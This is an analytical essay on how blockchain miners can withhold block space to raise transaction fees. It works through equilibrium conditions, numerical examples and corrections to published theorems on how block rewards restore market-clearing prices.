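The square bracket contains the demand left for the price-setting miner after its rivals have sold all their block space. Several miners may be large enough to set the price, so there can be several equilibria with different price-setters. When k is the same for all miners, there is always an equilibrium in which the largest miner sets the price. No miner has a reason to set a reserve price above what a single miner controlling all the block space would choose.

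### How share affects the price

With D(p) = 1 − p and Q = 3/4, the elasticity at p₀ = 1/4 is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, so three equal miners just pass the test. If one of them raised its price from 0.25 to 0.30, its sales would fall from 0.25 units to 0.20 and its revenue from 0.0625 to 0.06.

A larger miner does best with a higher price:

| Largest miner's share | Best price | Total block space sold | Its revenue at p₀ | Its revenue at the best price |
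|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0.250 | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 42.9% | 0.286 | 95.2% | 0.0804 | 0.0816 |
| 50% | 0.313 | 91.7% | 0.0938 | 0.0977 |
| 75% | 0.406 | 79.2% | 0.1406 | 0.1650 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 66.7% | 0.1875 | 0.2500 |

The second row uses miner 1's share from the earlier three-miner contest. When miner 1 withholds, users pay 14 per cent more for each unit of block space. Miner 1's revenue rises by only 1.6 per cent because it sells less, while its two rivals, which still sell everything, gain 14 per cent each. Each of two equal miners would likewise prefer the other to withhold.

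When there is room for everyone, even a small miner gains by withholding space. If Q = 1 in this example, the market-clearing price is zero, so the miner gives up no revenue by leaving space unsold. With three equal miners, the price-setter charges 1/6 and earns 1/36, while each of the others earns 1/18. With a hundred equal miners, one of them would still withhold space, but the price would be only 0.005.

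### Ethereum's burned fee

In Bitcoin, k is close to zero. Ethereum, whose block producers compete by locking up currency instead of hashing, charges a "base fee" for each transaction and destroys it, so the producer keeps only what users pay on top. Levy and colleagues treat the base fee as part of k. The producer can still sell its space however it likes, but each transaction it includes has the base fee as a cost.

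A higher k makes withholding more attractive. Leaving out a transaction costs the producer only the margin p₀ − k, while the gain from a higher price on its remaining sales is unchanged. For small price rises, the test becomes

x_i ≤ elasticity × (1 − k/p₀).

In the example with Q = 3/4, a cost of 0.15 per unit lowers the largest share at which a producer still sells all its units from 33.3 per cent to 13.3 per cent. Three equal producers would therefore no longer all sell out. One of them would raise the price to 0.325 and sell only 0.175 of its 0.25 units, which would increase its profit from 0.025 to 0.031.

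Two features of Ethereum weaken this effect. Penna and Schneider (2024), in *Serial Monopoly on Blockchains with Quasi-patient Users*, explain that the protocol targets half-full blocks and lowers the base fee after a block below that target. A producer that withheld space could therefore reduce k. Its rivals would also usually have room for the transactions it turned away, whereas the test assumes that they have already sold all their space.

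### When sellers choose their capacity

Economists have long studied sellers with limited capacity. In Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells, which leaves the price above cost. In Bertrand's 1883 version, firms choose prices and then produce whatever customers order, so with equal and constant costs they undercut one another until the price equals cost. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) combines the two in a model where two identical firms first build capacity, then see each other's capacity and post prices.

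Both firms charge the market-clearing price if neither has more capacity than it would want to sell, given the other firm's capacity. For two equal firms with demand D(p) = 1 − p and no production cost, this condition holds when each has a capacity of at most 1/3. The withholding test gives the same limit for two equal miners, since a miner with half the space passes only if the total space Q is at most 2/3.

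Above that limit the models differ. Suppose two sellers each have 3/8, for a total of 3/4. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, a seller receives the price it posts. If its rival charges more, it wants to raise its own price almost to the rival's, and then the rival wants to undercut it. No pair of fixed prices is stable, so both randomise their prices between 0.260 and 0.313 and earn an average of 0.098. In Levy and colleagues' auctions, a miner with a low reserve already receives the higher price, so it has no reason to raise its reserve towards its rival's. A pure equilibrium therefore exists, in which the price-setter earns 0.098 and the other miner earns 0.117.

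Kreps and Scheinkman also show that firms that must pay for capacity build only as much as they would sell in Cournot's model, then sell all of it. Miners cannot limit total capacity, because the protocol releases the same block space however little computing power they run. The contest therefore does nothing to keep the largest miner's share below the withholding limit.

### Users who can wait

The withholding test applies to patient users, such as people making non-urgent payments, who accept a place in any miner's block. Levy and colleagues describe blocks from different miners as identical products for these users, borrowing the term from industrial economics. Impatient users, such as people trading through financial applications on the ledger, want only the next block, so no other miner's block is a substitute.

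The miner of the next block is a monopolist to impatient users, however little computing power it has. If their demand for each block is D(p) = 1 − p and a block holds 3/4, the miner charges 0.5 and leaves a third of the block empty. It would charge the same price whether it found 90 per cent of all blocks or one in a thousand. Some newer protocols have experimental designs that let several producers add transactions to the same block, which would give impatient users a choice of seller.

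Nisan (2023), in *Serial Monopoly on Blockchains*, studies pricing when each block has a new monopolist and unserved users remain in the queue. Each miner maximises revenue from its own block only, and Nisan first assumes that users bid what a transaction is worth to them. New demand for every block is 1 − p, and each block holds 1 unit. The first miner charges 0.5 and serves the half of users with the highest values. The second can also sell to the users left over, so it earns more by charging 0.375 and selling 0.75 units. The third charges 0.292. By the fourth block, so many low-value users are waiting that a price of 0.219 would fill the block, but the miner would earn more by charging 0.5 again, which brings in 0.25. The price therefore jumps back up, and it continues to fluctuate irregularly even though new demand is the same for every block.

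Prices stay between the monopoly price and a lower limit, the price at which a full block earns the same revenue as monopoly pricing. Here the monopoly price is 0.5 and the lower limit is 0.25. Miners eventually serve every user who values a transaction at more than 0.25 and never serve those who value it at less. When Nisan simulated this pricing with data from 50 Ethereum blocks, miners earned 12 per cent more than under the actual rules, and the total value of the transactions served fell by 6.5 per cent.

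But patient users would not keep bidding their full values. Someone willing to pay 0.9 has no reason to pay 0.5 if the price will be 0.292 two blocks later. Nisan shows that when users take this into account, they never bid more than the market-clearing price, and every block sells out at that price.

This result relies on miners caring about only one block. A miner with a third of all blocks can withhold space in each, and its rivals do not have room for all the users it turns away. With D(p) = 1 − p and Q = 1, patient users pay nothing in Nisan's model but 1/6 in Levy and colleagues' model with three equal miners.

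Many users are only partly patient, and a queue does little to keep prices down if they leave it quickly. Penna and Schneider assume that a fraction of the waiting users give up after each block. In Nisan's example, if this fraction is more than about 17 per cent, the third miner already goes back to charging 0.5. For some demand curves, the price stays at the monopoly level even though some users wait.

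### Paying to jump the queue

Fees can also be positive when no miner withholds block space and blocks have enough room on average. In *An Economic Analysis of the Bitcoin Payment System*, Huberman, Leshno and Moallemi (2018) model transactions and blocks that arrive at random times, so queues form and users bid for priority. In equilibrium, each user pays a fee equal to the cost of the delay they impose on users who bid less. If a transaction pushes another out of the next block, and the sender of the delayed transaction would pay 2 dollars to avoid the extra wait, that cost includes those 2 dollars.

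In Huberman and colleagues' model, fees depend on congestion and on how much users lose by waiting, not on how much they value the service, as long as they value it enough to take part. Fees are negligible when blocks are less than half full and rise steeply as blocks approach capacity. In Levy and colleagues' model, which leaves out waiting time, a positive fee despite ample space would be a sign that miners are withholding space. Huberman and colleagues' result means that users could instead be paying for a shorter wait.

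Huberman and colleagues also argue that even a large miner cannot gain for long by withholding block space. They assume that many small miners with the same unit cost can enter freely. If withholding raises the reward per unit of computing power above that cost, small miners enter until it falls back. The large miner earns no more per unit than they do, because they receive the same fees without leaving space unsold.

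The withholding test holds shares fixed, so it leaves no time for this entry. The two models agree if there are enough identical miners, because each one's share is then too small for it to raise the price much, but they disagree when a large miner has cheap power that outsiders lack. If the network pays 1.4 per unit and the next potential entrant has a unit cost of 1.5, the reward can rise by up to 7 per cent before that entrant would join. Active miners might still buy more computing power in response, and the large miner might buy more to set a higher price.

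## What happens when miners choose investment and price together?

A miner that is too small to profit from withholding block space can buy more computing power until it is large enough. Checking its investment and its price separately misses this plan, because neither the extra investment nor the higher price is profitable on its own. Levy and colleagues prove that in every pure equilibrium, miners have the same shares as in a plain Tullock contest, whatever price users pay. When there is no block reward, they also derive how large the largest miner can be before some combination of extra investment and a higher price becomes profitable. That limit can be much lower than the one from the withholding test, and in some markets there is no pure equilibrium.

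### Why the price does not change the shares

In the model, each miner chooses its investment and its reserve price at the same time, and users then bid. Suppose users end up paying p. A miner that sells all its space earns p − k per unit after the processing cost k, plus the block reward B, so its profit is

Q · x_i · (p − k + B) − c_i · q_i.

This is the profit from a Tullock contest with a prize of Y = Q(p − k + B). The price-setter earns less, because all the unsold space, Q − D(p), belongs to it. Its profit is

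Q · x_i · (p − k + B) − (p − k)(Q − D(p)) − c_i · q_i.

The extra term does not contain q_i. As long as the price stays at p, users buy D(p) units in total and the rivals sell everything they have. If the price-setter invests more and takes one unit of block space from its rivals, it sells one more unit and they sell one fewer. An extra unit of block space is therefore worth p − k + B to every miner, including the price-setter, which already has space left over.

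Each miner's marginal return is therefore the same as in a Tullock contest with prize Y. Levy and colleagues use this to show that, in any pure equilibrium with price p, each miner has its usual share, max(0, 1 − c_i/c*), and total investment is Q(p − k + B)/c* (Theorem 3.4).

Once the shares are known, the pricing results leave only two kinds of candidate equilibrium. Either all the space sells at the market-clearing price p₀ and every miner passes the withholding test, or a single miner sets the higher price that is optimal given its share. The theorem does not guarantee that any of these candidates is an equilibrium, because its proof covers only changes in investment that leave the price and the price-setter unchanged.

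### Price-setters that cannot cover their costs

A price-setter pays for as much computing power as a rival with the same share but sells less block space. Substituting the equilibrium shares into its profit gives

Y · x_i² − (p − k)(Q − D(p)),

which is the ordinary Tullock profit minus the margin it gives up on unsold space. If the second term is larger, the miner would do better to invest nothing.

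Levy and colleagues give an example of a market with no pure equilibrium. Three miners have a unit cost of 1, demand is D(p) = 1 − p, total block space is Q = 1, and there is no block reward or processing cost. The market-clearing price is zero, so in the only candidate for a pure equilibrium, one miner withholds space and charges 1/6. The threshold is c* = 3/2, total investment is 1/9, and each miner pays 1/27 for its computing power. The price-setter sells half of its space for 1/36 and so loses 1/108, while each rival makes a profit of 1/54. The price-setter would do better by leaving, which rules out the candidate.

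With two equal miners and Q = 3/4, the price-setter charges 0.3125 and does cover its costs. Each miner pays 0.0586 for computing power, which leaves the price-setter with 0.0391 and its rival with 0.0586. Neither can gain by changing its investment, its reserve price or both, so this is an equilibrium.

The price-setter keeps less here than the 0.0469 each miner would keep if both sold everything at 0.25. But at 0.25 either miner could gain by raising its price. The higher price makes computing power more valuable, so both miners spend 25 per cent more on it. The price-setter loses more from this extra spending than it gains by withholding.

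*Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects* (2019) studies firms that choose capacity and price together when crowding worsens their service. It proves that every such game has a pure equilibrium, and that two equilibria can differ only in the prices of firms that build no capacity. A crowded service loses customers gradually, whereas a miner can sell all of its block space at full value but nothing beyond that capacity.

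### Ten miners that pass both tests

The market-clearing candidate can also fail, even when every miner passes both separate tests. Suppose ten miners each have a unit cost of 1, with D(p) = 1 − p, Q = 0.9 and, again, no block reward or processing cost. The market-clearing price is 0.10, so the prize is 0.09. Each miner invests 0.0081, receives 10 per cent of the block space and earns 0.0090, for a profit of 0.0009.

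The investments are a Nash equilibrium of the Tullock contest, so no miner gains by changing its investment while the price stays at 0.10. Each miner's share of 10 per cent is below the withholding test's limit of 0.10/0.90, or 11.1 per cent, so no miner gains by raising its price while its share stays the same.

One miner can raise its profit by changing its investment and price together. Its nine rivals have invested 0.0729 in total, so it can raise its share to 40 per cent by investing 0.0486, six times its original amount. It then has 0.36 units of block space and its rivals have 0.54. If it charges 0.23, users want 0.77 units and buy 0.54 from the rivals. The miner sells the remaining 0.23 units for 0.0529, pays 0.0486 for its computing power and keeps 0.0043, almost five times its original profit.

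The miner would not gain by raising only its investment or only its price. With a 40 per cent share and a price of 0.10, it would earn 0.0360 in revenue but make a net loss of 0.0126. With a 10 per cent share and a price of 0.23, it would sell nothing, because its rivals' 0.81 units would more than meet demand at that price.

The loss formula for overinvestment shows what each larger share costs the miner at the old price. This can be set against the gain from charging the best price for that share:

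| New share | Best price | Loss from investing more | Gain from the higher price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| 30% | 0.185 | 0.0051 | 0.0072 | 0.0030 |
| 40% | 0.230 | 0.0135 | 0.0169 | 0.0043 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.0288 | 0.0306 | 0.0027 |
| 60% | 0.320 | 0.0563 | 0.0484 | −0.0070 |

Up to a share of 11.1 per cent, the miner pays for extra computing power but gains nothing from pricing. The gain from pricing exceeds the loss from extra investment at a share of about 14 per cent, and investing more and raising the price together stays profitable up to about 53 per cent. We would therefore miss this option if we checked only small changes, just as we would miss the option of leaving a contest when α is above 1. The two decisions reinforce each other because a larger share makes a higher price worth charging, which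 in turn makes every unit of block space more valuable.

Overinvestment helps rivals here, though it normally hurts them. Each of the nine rivals now has only 0.06 units of block space but sells it at 0.23, so its profit rises from 0.0009 to 0.0057, which is more than the miner that raised the price keeps.

The new situation is not an equilibrium either. At a price of 0.23, another unit of computing power would earn each rival about 1.59 and cost 1, so they would all expand and reduce the large miner's share. By Theorem 3.4, every miner must have a 10 per cent share in any pure equilibrium. With that share, nobody wants to withhold, so the price returns to 0.10 and the original plan becomes profitable again. This market therefore has no pure equilibrium, although both separate tests suggested one.

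### The exact condition

To rule out every plan of this kind, one has to compare the market-clearing outcome with all combinations of share and price. Suppose there is no block reward and miner i leaves its rivals a share y of the block space, keeping 1 − y. It then sets a price at which users buy a fraction z of all the space. Let D⁻¹(zQ) be that price, and define

m(z) = z · (D⁻¹(zQ) − k)/(D⁻¹(Q) − k).

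The ratio m(z) is the total margin from selling a fraction z of the space, divided by the total margin from selling all of it. If selling 90 per cent of the space would bring in 1.5 times the margin from selling all of it, m(0.9) is 1.5. The paper's main text leaves k out of this ratio, but the appendix includes it.

The rivals sell all their space, so miner i makes a fraction 1 − y/z of the sales. Leaving them only y costs it Y(1 − x_i)²(1/y − 1) in computing power, where x_i is its equilibrium share. Its profit is therefore

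Y · [(1 − y/z) · m(z) − (1 − x_i)² · (1/y − 1)].

For a given z, the best choice is y = (1 − x_i) · √(z/m(z)), which gives a profit of

Y · [m(z) − 2(1 − x_i) · √(m(z)/z) + (1 − x_i)²].

When z = 1, m(z) is also 1 and this reduces to Y · x_i², the ordinary Tullock profit. The market-clearing candidate is an equilibrium exactly when no smaller z gives more. Rearranging yields the condition in Theorem 3.5 of Levy and colleagues:

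x_i ≤ 1 − (m(z) − 1)/(2 · (√(m(z)/z) − 1)) for every z between 0 and 1.

The right side is the same for every miner, so if the largest one meets the condition, all of them do.

### How many equal miners are enough?

Levy and colleagues apply the condition to D(p) = 1 − p with Q = 3/4 and find a limit of one third, so three equal miners are enough. The withholding test gives the same limit. Further calculations from the theorem, for the same demand curve with no block reward or processing cost, show where the two tests part:

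| Block space Q | Price p₀ | Largest share allowed by the withholding test | Equal miners needed | Largest share allowed by the exact condition | Equal miners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33.3% | 3 | 33.3% | 3 |
| 0.833 | 0.167 | 20% | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 13.6% | 8 | 11.5% | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 11.1% | 9 | 6.1% | 17 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 9.9% | 11 | 2.8% | 36 |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 8.7% | 12 | none | no number |

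As z approaches 1, the exact condition becomes the withholding test for small price rises. If Q is at most 5/6, the condition is hardest to meet in this limit, so the two tests coincide. Above 5/6, a large price rise is more tempting than a small one. At Q = 0.9, the condition is hardest to meet when z is about 0.88. Selling 88 per cent of the space at 0.205 brings in 81 per cent more than selling all of it at 0.10, and only miners with shares below 6.1 per cent find the necessary investment too expensive.

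Above a Q of about 0.917, no number of equal miners is enough to stop one of them from profiting by investing more and raising its price. Fees are then so low that miners spend very little on computing power, so a small investment can win a large share of the block space. At Q = 0.95, for example, the prize is only 0.0475. With any number of miners, one of them could win half the block space by investing at most that amount, then charge 0.2625 and earn 0.0689 in fees.

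This qualifies a remark by Levy and colleagues that the market-clearing outcome becomes an equilibrium with sufficiently many identical miners. With this demand curve and no block reward, that is true only if the market-clearing price is above about 0.083. A block reward raises total spending on mining, which makes a large share more expensive to buy.

### A simpler condition

The exact condition requires the whole demand curve. Theorem 3.5 also includes a cruder one that needs only the amount of space users would take at a price of zero, D(0), provided demand is regular. For D(p) = 1 − p, the expression p + D(p)/D′(p) is 2p − 1, which rises with p, so the demand curve in all these examples qualifies. If demand is regular and the largest miner's share satisfies

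x_1 ≤ 1 − 1/(D(0)/Q − 1),

then selling all the space is an equilibrium, with or without a block reward.

Regularity makes total revenue concave in the quantity sold. This limits how much more a miner could earn by selling less, which puts an upper bound on m(z). Under the simple condition, the largest miner can have a share of up to 75 per cent if users would take five times the available space at a price of zero, and up to a third if they would take two and a half times. If they would take less than twice the space, the condition cannot hold, although an equilibrium may still exist. At Q = 0.9, users would take 1.11 times the space, so the condition does not establish that 17 miners are enough.

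For n equal miners and D(p) = 1 − p, the condition simplifies to Q ≤ (n − 1)/(2n − 1). Levy, Weinberg and Zhou mistakenly print (n − 1)/(2n), but the error is harmless because their limit is stricter. For ten miners, it is 0.45 instead of 0.474. They also note that the result is unimpressive for this demand curve, since even a single miner controlling the whole network would sell everything if Q were at most 1/2.

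A second, more important correction applies when processing a transaction has a cost k. The condition should then use D(k), the demand from users willing to pay at least k, instead of D(0). The printed condition is right when k = 0. But suppose that D(p) = 1 − p, Q = 0.4 and k = 0.5. Three equal miners would meet the printed condition, which allows a share of one third. At the market-clearing price of 0.6, however, any one of them could raise its price to 0.617 and increase its profit before mining costs from 0.0133 to 0.0136. The condition with D(k) correctly fails in this case.

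### The order of moves

The assumption that miners choose investment and price simultaneously is strong, since a sixfold increase in one miner's computing power would soon show up in the network's total hashrate. Kreps and Scheinkman stress that the solution to a game like this depends on the form of the game as well as on what firms choose.

In the ten-miner example, the market-clearing outcome would still fail if the other nine miners saw the expansion before setting their reserve prices. Each would have a 6.7 per cent share, too small to gain from withholding, so the large miner would still set the price at 0.23. The other miners could stop the plan only by changing their investment too. If they could expand quickly, the large miner would lose much of its new share before it had earned back the cost of the machines.

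The order of investment and pricing matters more for Theorem 3.4, because its proof holds the price-setter's reserve fixed while each miner considers investing a little more. If miners invested first and priced later, a rival that bought more computing power would shrink the price-setter's share, and the price-setter would then choose a lower price. The rival's marginal return would therefore be smaller than in a Tullock contest, and the shares could differ from the Tullock ones. This problem does not arise where every miner sells all its space and small changes in share leave the price at p₀.

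The plan's revenue also depends on which users the rivals serve. In simultaneous auctions everyone pays the same price, so users who value a transaction at less than 0.23 drop out. If rivals instead kept selling at posted prices of 0.10, some of those users would take the cheap space, leaving more high-value users for the expanding miner. *Existence of equilibria in quantum Bertrand-Edgeworth duopoly game* (2010) compares the two cases for a pair of sellers with limited capacity. With demand of 1 − p, both sellers charge the market-clearing price at capacities up to 1/3 each if high-value buyers are served first, but only up to 1/4 each if the cheap units go to buyers in proportion. Uniform prices across blocks therefore protect users more than posted prices would.

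### Is the largest miner's share the right measure of decentralisation?

Levy and colleagues conclude that if any measure of decentralisation affects what users pay, it is the size of the largest miner. Their theorems support this by showing that, for a given demand curve, block space, processing cost and block reward, whether all the space can sell at p₀ depends on the largest miner's share and not on how the other miners divide the rest.

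In a network of five equal miners, the largest share is 20 per cent. It is about the same in a network where one miner has a unit cost of 0.8 and a very large number of rivals have a unit cost of 1. At Q = 5/6 with linear demand, both networks are at the limit, and users pay the same price. The Herfindahl index is 0.2 in the first network and about 0.04 in the second, so it ranks the second as far less concentrated. The index is still the right guide to how much of the prize miners spend, but not to what users pay.

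However, networks with different demand cannot be ranked by the largest miner's share. With linear demand and no block reward, a largest share of 10 per cent is small enough for a market-clearing equilibrium at Q = 0.88 but too large at Q = 0.90. When Q is above 0.917, no such equilibrium exists however many equal miners the network is split into. How crowded the blocks are can therefore matter more than the number of miners.

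When the largest miner is above the limit, its share does not always determine the price either, because there may be no pure equilibrium, as with the ten miners, or more than one candidate equilibrium. For example, when the miners with unit costs of 0.8, 1 and 1 compete at Q = 0.9, the candidate price is 0.243 if miner 1 withholds and 0.179 if one of the others does.

The result also requires every miner to have the same processing cost. At Q = 3/4, a miner with no processing cost and a 30 per cent share would sell everything, while one with a processing cost of 0.15 and a 20 per cent share would gain by withholding. Levy and colleagues extend the model to unequal processing costs in an appendix. A miner's equilibrium share then depends on its margin per transaction as well as its unit cost of computing power, so the price and the block reward affect the shares, and the miner with the lowest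 computing cost is not necessarily the largest.

Different thresholds matter for who ends up owning the blocks in the ledger. In *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining* (2026), if one miner has more computing power than any other, there is always an equilibrium in which it eventually owns all the blocks, even if it has less than half of the total computing power. The paper proves that if the miner has more than half, this happens in every equilibrium. The one-half threshold does not depend on users' demand, whereas the limit for pricing can be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

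Shares also leave out geography. *The Price of Decentralization in Block Building* (2026) models several builders, who assemble transactions into blocks and choose where to locate. They may crowd around the same sources of valuable transactions and leave other sources poorly served, even when their rewards are fairly equal. Such a network would look well decentralised if measured by the largest share, but in the model this clustering weakens fair access and resistance to censorship.

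Finally, the relevant share is the combined share of all miners that coordinate investment and price, even if they are separate companies. Levy and colleagues assume a fixed set of separate miners, but acknowledge that miners might merge or collude and that all of them together could charge the monopoly price. An agreement between just two miners could be enough to upset the market-clearing equilibrium. With twenty equal miners at Q = 0.9, each has 5 per cent and the market-clearing outcome is an equilibrium. If two of them merged without lowering their costs, then by Theorem 3.4 the merged company would have the same share as each of the other eighteen, about 5.3 per cent, and market clearing would still be an equilibrium. But if the two kept their combined 10 per cent of the computing power and coordinated their plans, they could profit from the same kind of expansion as a miner in the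 ten-miner example.

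## Can a block reward make overinvestment for pricing power unprofitable?

A large enough block reward can make overinvestment for pricing power unprofitable, provided that every miner's equilibrium share is strictly below the limit set by the withholding test. The reward makes a larger share more expensive to win but adds nothing to what a miner gains by raising its price. For the ten miners whose market-clearing outcome failed to be an equilibrium, a reward worth about 45 per cent of the fee is enough. If the largest miner's share is above the limit, no reward can make market clearing an equilibrium.

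### Why the reward discourages expansion

A block reward increases what a miner loses in the contest by overinvesting. A reward of B per unit of block space raises the prize at the market-clearing price to Y = Q(p₀ − k + B), and all miners increase their investment in proportion. Their shares stay the same, but each percentage point becomes more expensive to take from the others. A miner that raises its share x_i by w collects more of the reward, but on balance it loses Y · w²/(1 − x_i − w) in the contest alone, and this loss grows in proportion to the prize.

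The gain from pricing does not depend on B, because miners collect the reward whether or not their blocks are full.

In the earlier example, ten miners share 0.9 units of block space and sell it at 0.10. Without a reward, a miner could raise its profit from 0.0009 to 0.0043 by expanding to a 40 per cent share and charging 0.23. With a reward of 0.045 per unit, the nine rivals together invest 0.1057 instead of 0.0729, so a 40 per cent share costs 0.0705 instead of 0.0486. The expanding miner still earns 0.0529 in fees and also collects 0.0162 in block rewards, but it loses 0.0014 overall, whereas it would have earned 0.0013 without expanding.

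### A larger reward preserves every equilibrium

Levy and colleagues prove two results about the reward. The first, Proposition 3.6 (Proposition 12 in the conference version of their paper), starts from any pure equilibrium with price p and reward B. If the reward rises to B′, there is an equilibrium with the same price, reserves and shares, in which every miner multiplies its investment by

(p − k + B′)/(p − k + B).

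To see why, write this factor as 1 + s. When all miners scale up their investment by the same factor, their shares do not change, and neither does their fee revenue. Now suppose that one miner deviates. The change in its profit under the larger reward is the sum of two parts:

- the change in profit that the corresponding deviation would have caused under the old reward
- s times the change in profit that it would have caused in a plain Tullock contest with prize Q(p − k + B)

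The first part cannot be positive because the miners were in equilibrium under the old reward. The second cannot be positive because, by Theorem 3.4, their investments were also an equilibrium of that Tullock contest. The deviation is therefore not profitable.

The printed proposition gives the scaling factor as 1 + (B′ − B)/(Q(p − k + B)), which has an extra Q in the denominator and agrees with Theorem 3.4 only if Q = 1. For the ten miners, raising the reward from zero to 0.045 should multiply investment by 1.45, but the printed factor is 1.5. The proof works once the extra Q is removed.

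The proposition implies that if market clearing is an equilibrium at one block reward, it is also an equilibrium at every larger one.

Equilibria with high prices survive too, and a reward can even create them. In the earlier market with three equal miners and Q = 1, there was no pure equilibrium because the price-setter lost 1/108. Its profit with a reward is

(1/6 + B)/9 − 1/36,

which reaches zero at B = 1/12. From that point on, there is an equilibrium in which one miner leaves half of its block space unsold and users pay 1/6. No reward can bring the price down to the market-clearing level of zero, because a miner of any size would then gain by withholding.

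### Unequal processing costs

The proof of Proposition 3.6 works only if all miners compete for the same prize. If processing costs differ, a larger reward changes the miners' shares, and Levy and colleagues note in the full version of their paper that the proposition no longer holds.

The following example shows how a block reward can do harm. Suppose demand is 1 − p and Q = 0.75, so the market-clearing price is 0.25. Four miners pay 1 per unit of computing power and have no processing cost. A fifth pays only 0.65 per unit of computing power, but also pays 0.1 to process each unit of transactions. Without a reward, the fifth miner earns 0.15 per unit sold after processing costs, while the others earn 0.25. In equilibrium, the fifth miner has a 14.8 per cent share and each of the others has 21.3 per cent.

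The withholding limit is 20 per cent for the fifth miner and 33.3 per cent for the rest, so every miner passes. The exact condition gives the same limits here, which means market clearing is an equilibrium.

A reward of 0.1 raises the fifth miner's earnings per unit from 0.15 to 0.25 and the others' from 0.25 to 0.35. The proportional increase is much larger for the fifth miner, so its share rises to 25.9 per cent. That share is above the miner's limit, and it would now earn more by charging 0.272 than 0.25. The reward therefore eliminates the market-clearing equilibrium, because it increases the share of the miner with the strongest incentive to withhold.

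### Why some finite reward is enough

The second result, Proposition 3.7 (Proposition 13 in the conference version), returns to equal processing costs. If every miner's share is strictly below the withholding limit, there is a finite reward at which market clearing is an equilibrium.

Let g be the gap between the largest miner's share and the limit. For the ten miners, the limit is 11.1 per cent and each miner's share is 10 per cent, so g is 1.1 percentage points, or 1/90. The proof splits any deviation into two steps, in which a miner first changes its investment while the price stays at p₀ and then changes its reserve price.

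The first step cannot raise the miner's profit, because the original investments are an equilibrium of the Tullock contest. If its share has grown by g or less, the miner still passes the withholding test and gains nothing from a higher price in the second step, so the deviation as a whole does not raise its profit.

If the share has grown by more than g, a higher price may be profitable. But the first step has already cost the miner at least Y · g²/2, by the simple lower bound on the loss from overinvestment. The second step cannot add more than X, the profit before mining costs of a monopolist that owned all the block space. The deviation therefore fails if

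Y · g²/2 ≥ X.

The prize Y includes Q · B, so the left side grows without limit as the reward rises, while X stays the same. It is enough that

B ≥ 2X/(Q · g²).

Other miners have smaller shares and therefore wider gaps, so a reward that deters the largest miner from overinvesting also deters the rest. Levy and colleagues assume throughout that monopoly profit is finite. Without that assumption, no fixed reward would be sure to exceed monopoly profit.

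The proof in the full version mistakenly subtracts the limit from the miner's share, instead of the share from the limit, and treats amounts of block space as if they were shares. As a result, its final formula is B ≥ 2X/ε², where ε is the gap measured in units of block space. Correcting these slips changes the bound on B but not the conclusion.

### The reward that ten miners need

For a particular market, one can calculate the smallest sufficient reward directly. If one of the ten miners raises its share by w, it owns 0.09 + 0.9w units of block space. With linear demand, its best price is halfway between 0.10 and that amount, provided the amount is above 0.10. This is the case once w exceeds 1/90. Compared with selling everything at 0.10, the higher price adds

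(0.9w − 0.01)²/4.

The loss in the contest is

(0.09 + 0.9B) · w²/(0.9 − w).

For three different rewards, the figures are:

| New share | Gain from the higher price | Loss if B = 0 | Loss if B = 0.02 | Loss if B = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.00031 | 0.00026 | 0.00032 | 0.00038 |
| 20% | 0.00160 | 0.00113 | 0.00135 | 0.00163 |
| 23.6% | 0.00316 | 0.00218 | 0.00261 | 0.00316 |
| 30% | 0.00723 | 0.00514 | 0.00617 | 0.00746 |
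| 40% | 0.01690 | 0.01350 | 0.01620 | 0.01958 |
| 50% | 0.03063 | 0.02880 | 0.03456 | 0.04176 |

A reward of 0.02 narrows the range of profitable shares from about 14–53 per cent to about 15–43 per cent, and from a reward of 0.04496 no share is profitable. The last plan to become unprofitable is an expansion to 23.6 per cent, where the gain and the loss at that reward are both about 0.0032.

At this reward, users pay 0.10 per unit in the only pure equilibrium. The prize rises from 0.09 to 0.1305, and block rewards make up 31 per cent of it. Ten equal miners spend 90 per cent of any prize on computing power, so they spend about 0.0365 of the additional 0.0405.

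The same calculation gives the smallest reward for other markets with linear demand, equal miners and no processing cost:

| Block space Q | Market-clearing price | Equal miners | Smallest sufficient reward | Reward relative to the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.0450 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.0197 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 15 | 0.0042 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 17 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.144 | 287% |
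| 0.95 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.071 | 143% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No limit | 0.063 | 126% |

At Q = 0.95, no number of equal miners is enough to make overinvestment unprofitable without a block reward. A reward can make it unprofitable, but it has to be larger than the fee. The reward needed is smaller when there are more miners.

In Bitcoin, the ratio of block rewards to fees has mostly been well above every value in the table, but each halving reduces it. Suppose the ten miners start with a reward of 0.32 per unit, and the number of miners and users' demand stay the same. Successive halvings cut the reward to 0.16, 0.08 and then 0.04, and at the third the market loses its only pure equilibrium. Stronger demand could make up for the smaller reward by raising the market-clearing price.

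### A guarantee is not an estimate

The general formula from the proof gives a much larger figure for the ten miners. A monopolist would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25, so X = 0.25. With g = 1/90 and Q = 0.9, the formula gives a required reward of 4,500 per unit of block space, or 5,000 in the printed version. The 4,500 figure is 45,000 times the fee and about 100,000 times the reward actually needed.

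The figure is so high because the proof compares the smallest possible loss with the largest possible gain, although no single deviation produces both. Under the lower bound, a miner that adds just over 1.1 percentage points to its share may lose as little as 1/16,200 of the prize, but it also gains almost nothing from a higher price. To earn 0.25 in fees, a miner would have to own nearly all the block space, and its loss in the contest would then be very large.

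Using the exact loss from adding 1.1 points, which is 1/7,200 of the prize instead of 1/16,200, lowers the required reward only from 4,500 to about 2,000. Most of the excess in the required reward comes from using monopoly profit as the possible gain from such a small expansion.

The formula also gets worse as the largest miner's share approaches the limit, because it divides by the square of the gap between them. If the largest miner had 11 per cent of the block space instead of 10, the gap would be a tenth as wide and the formula would give a required reward of 450,000. A direct calculation with the same demand curve gives about 0.08.

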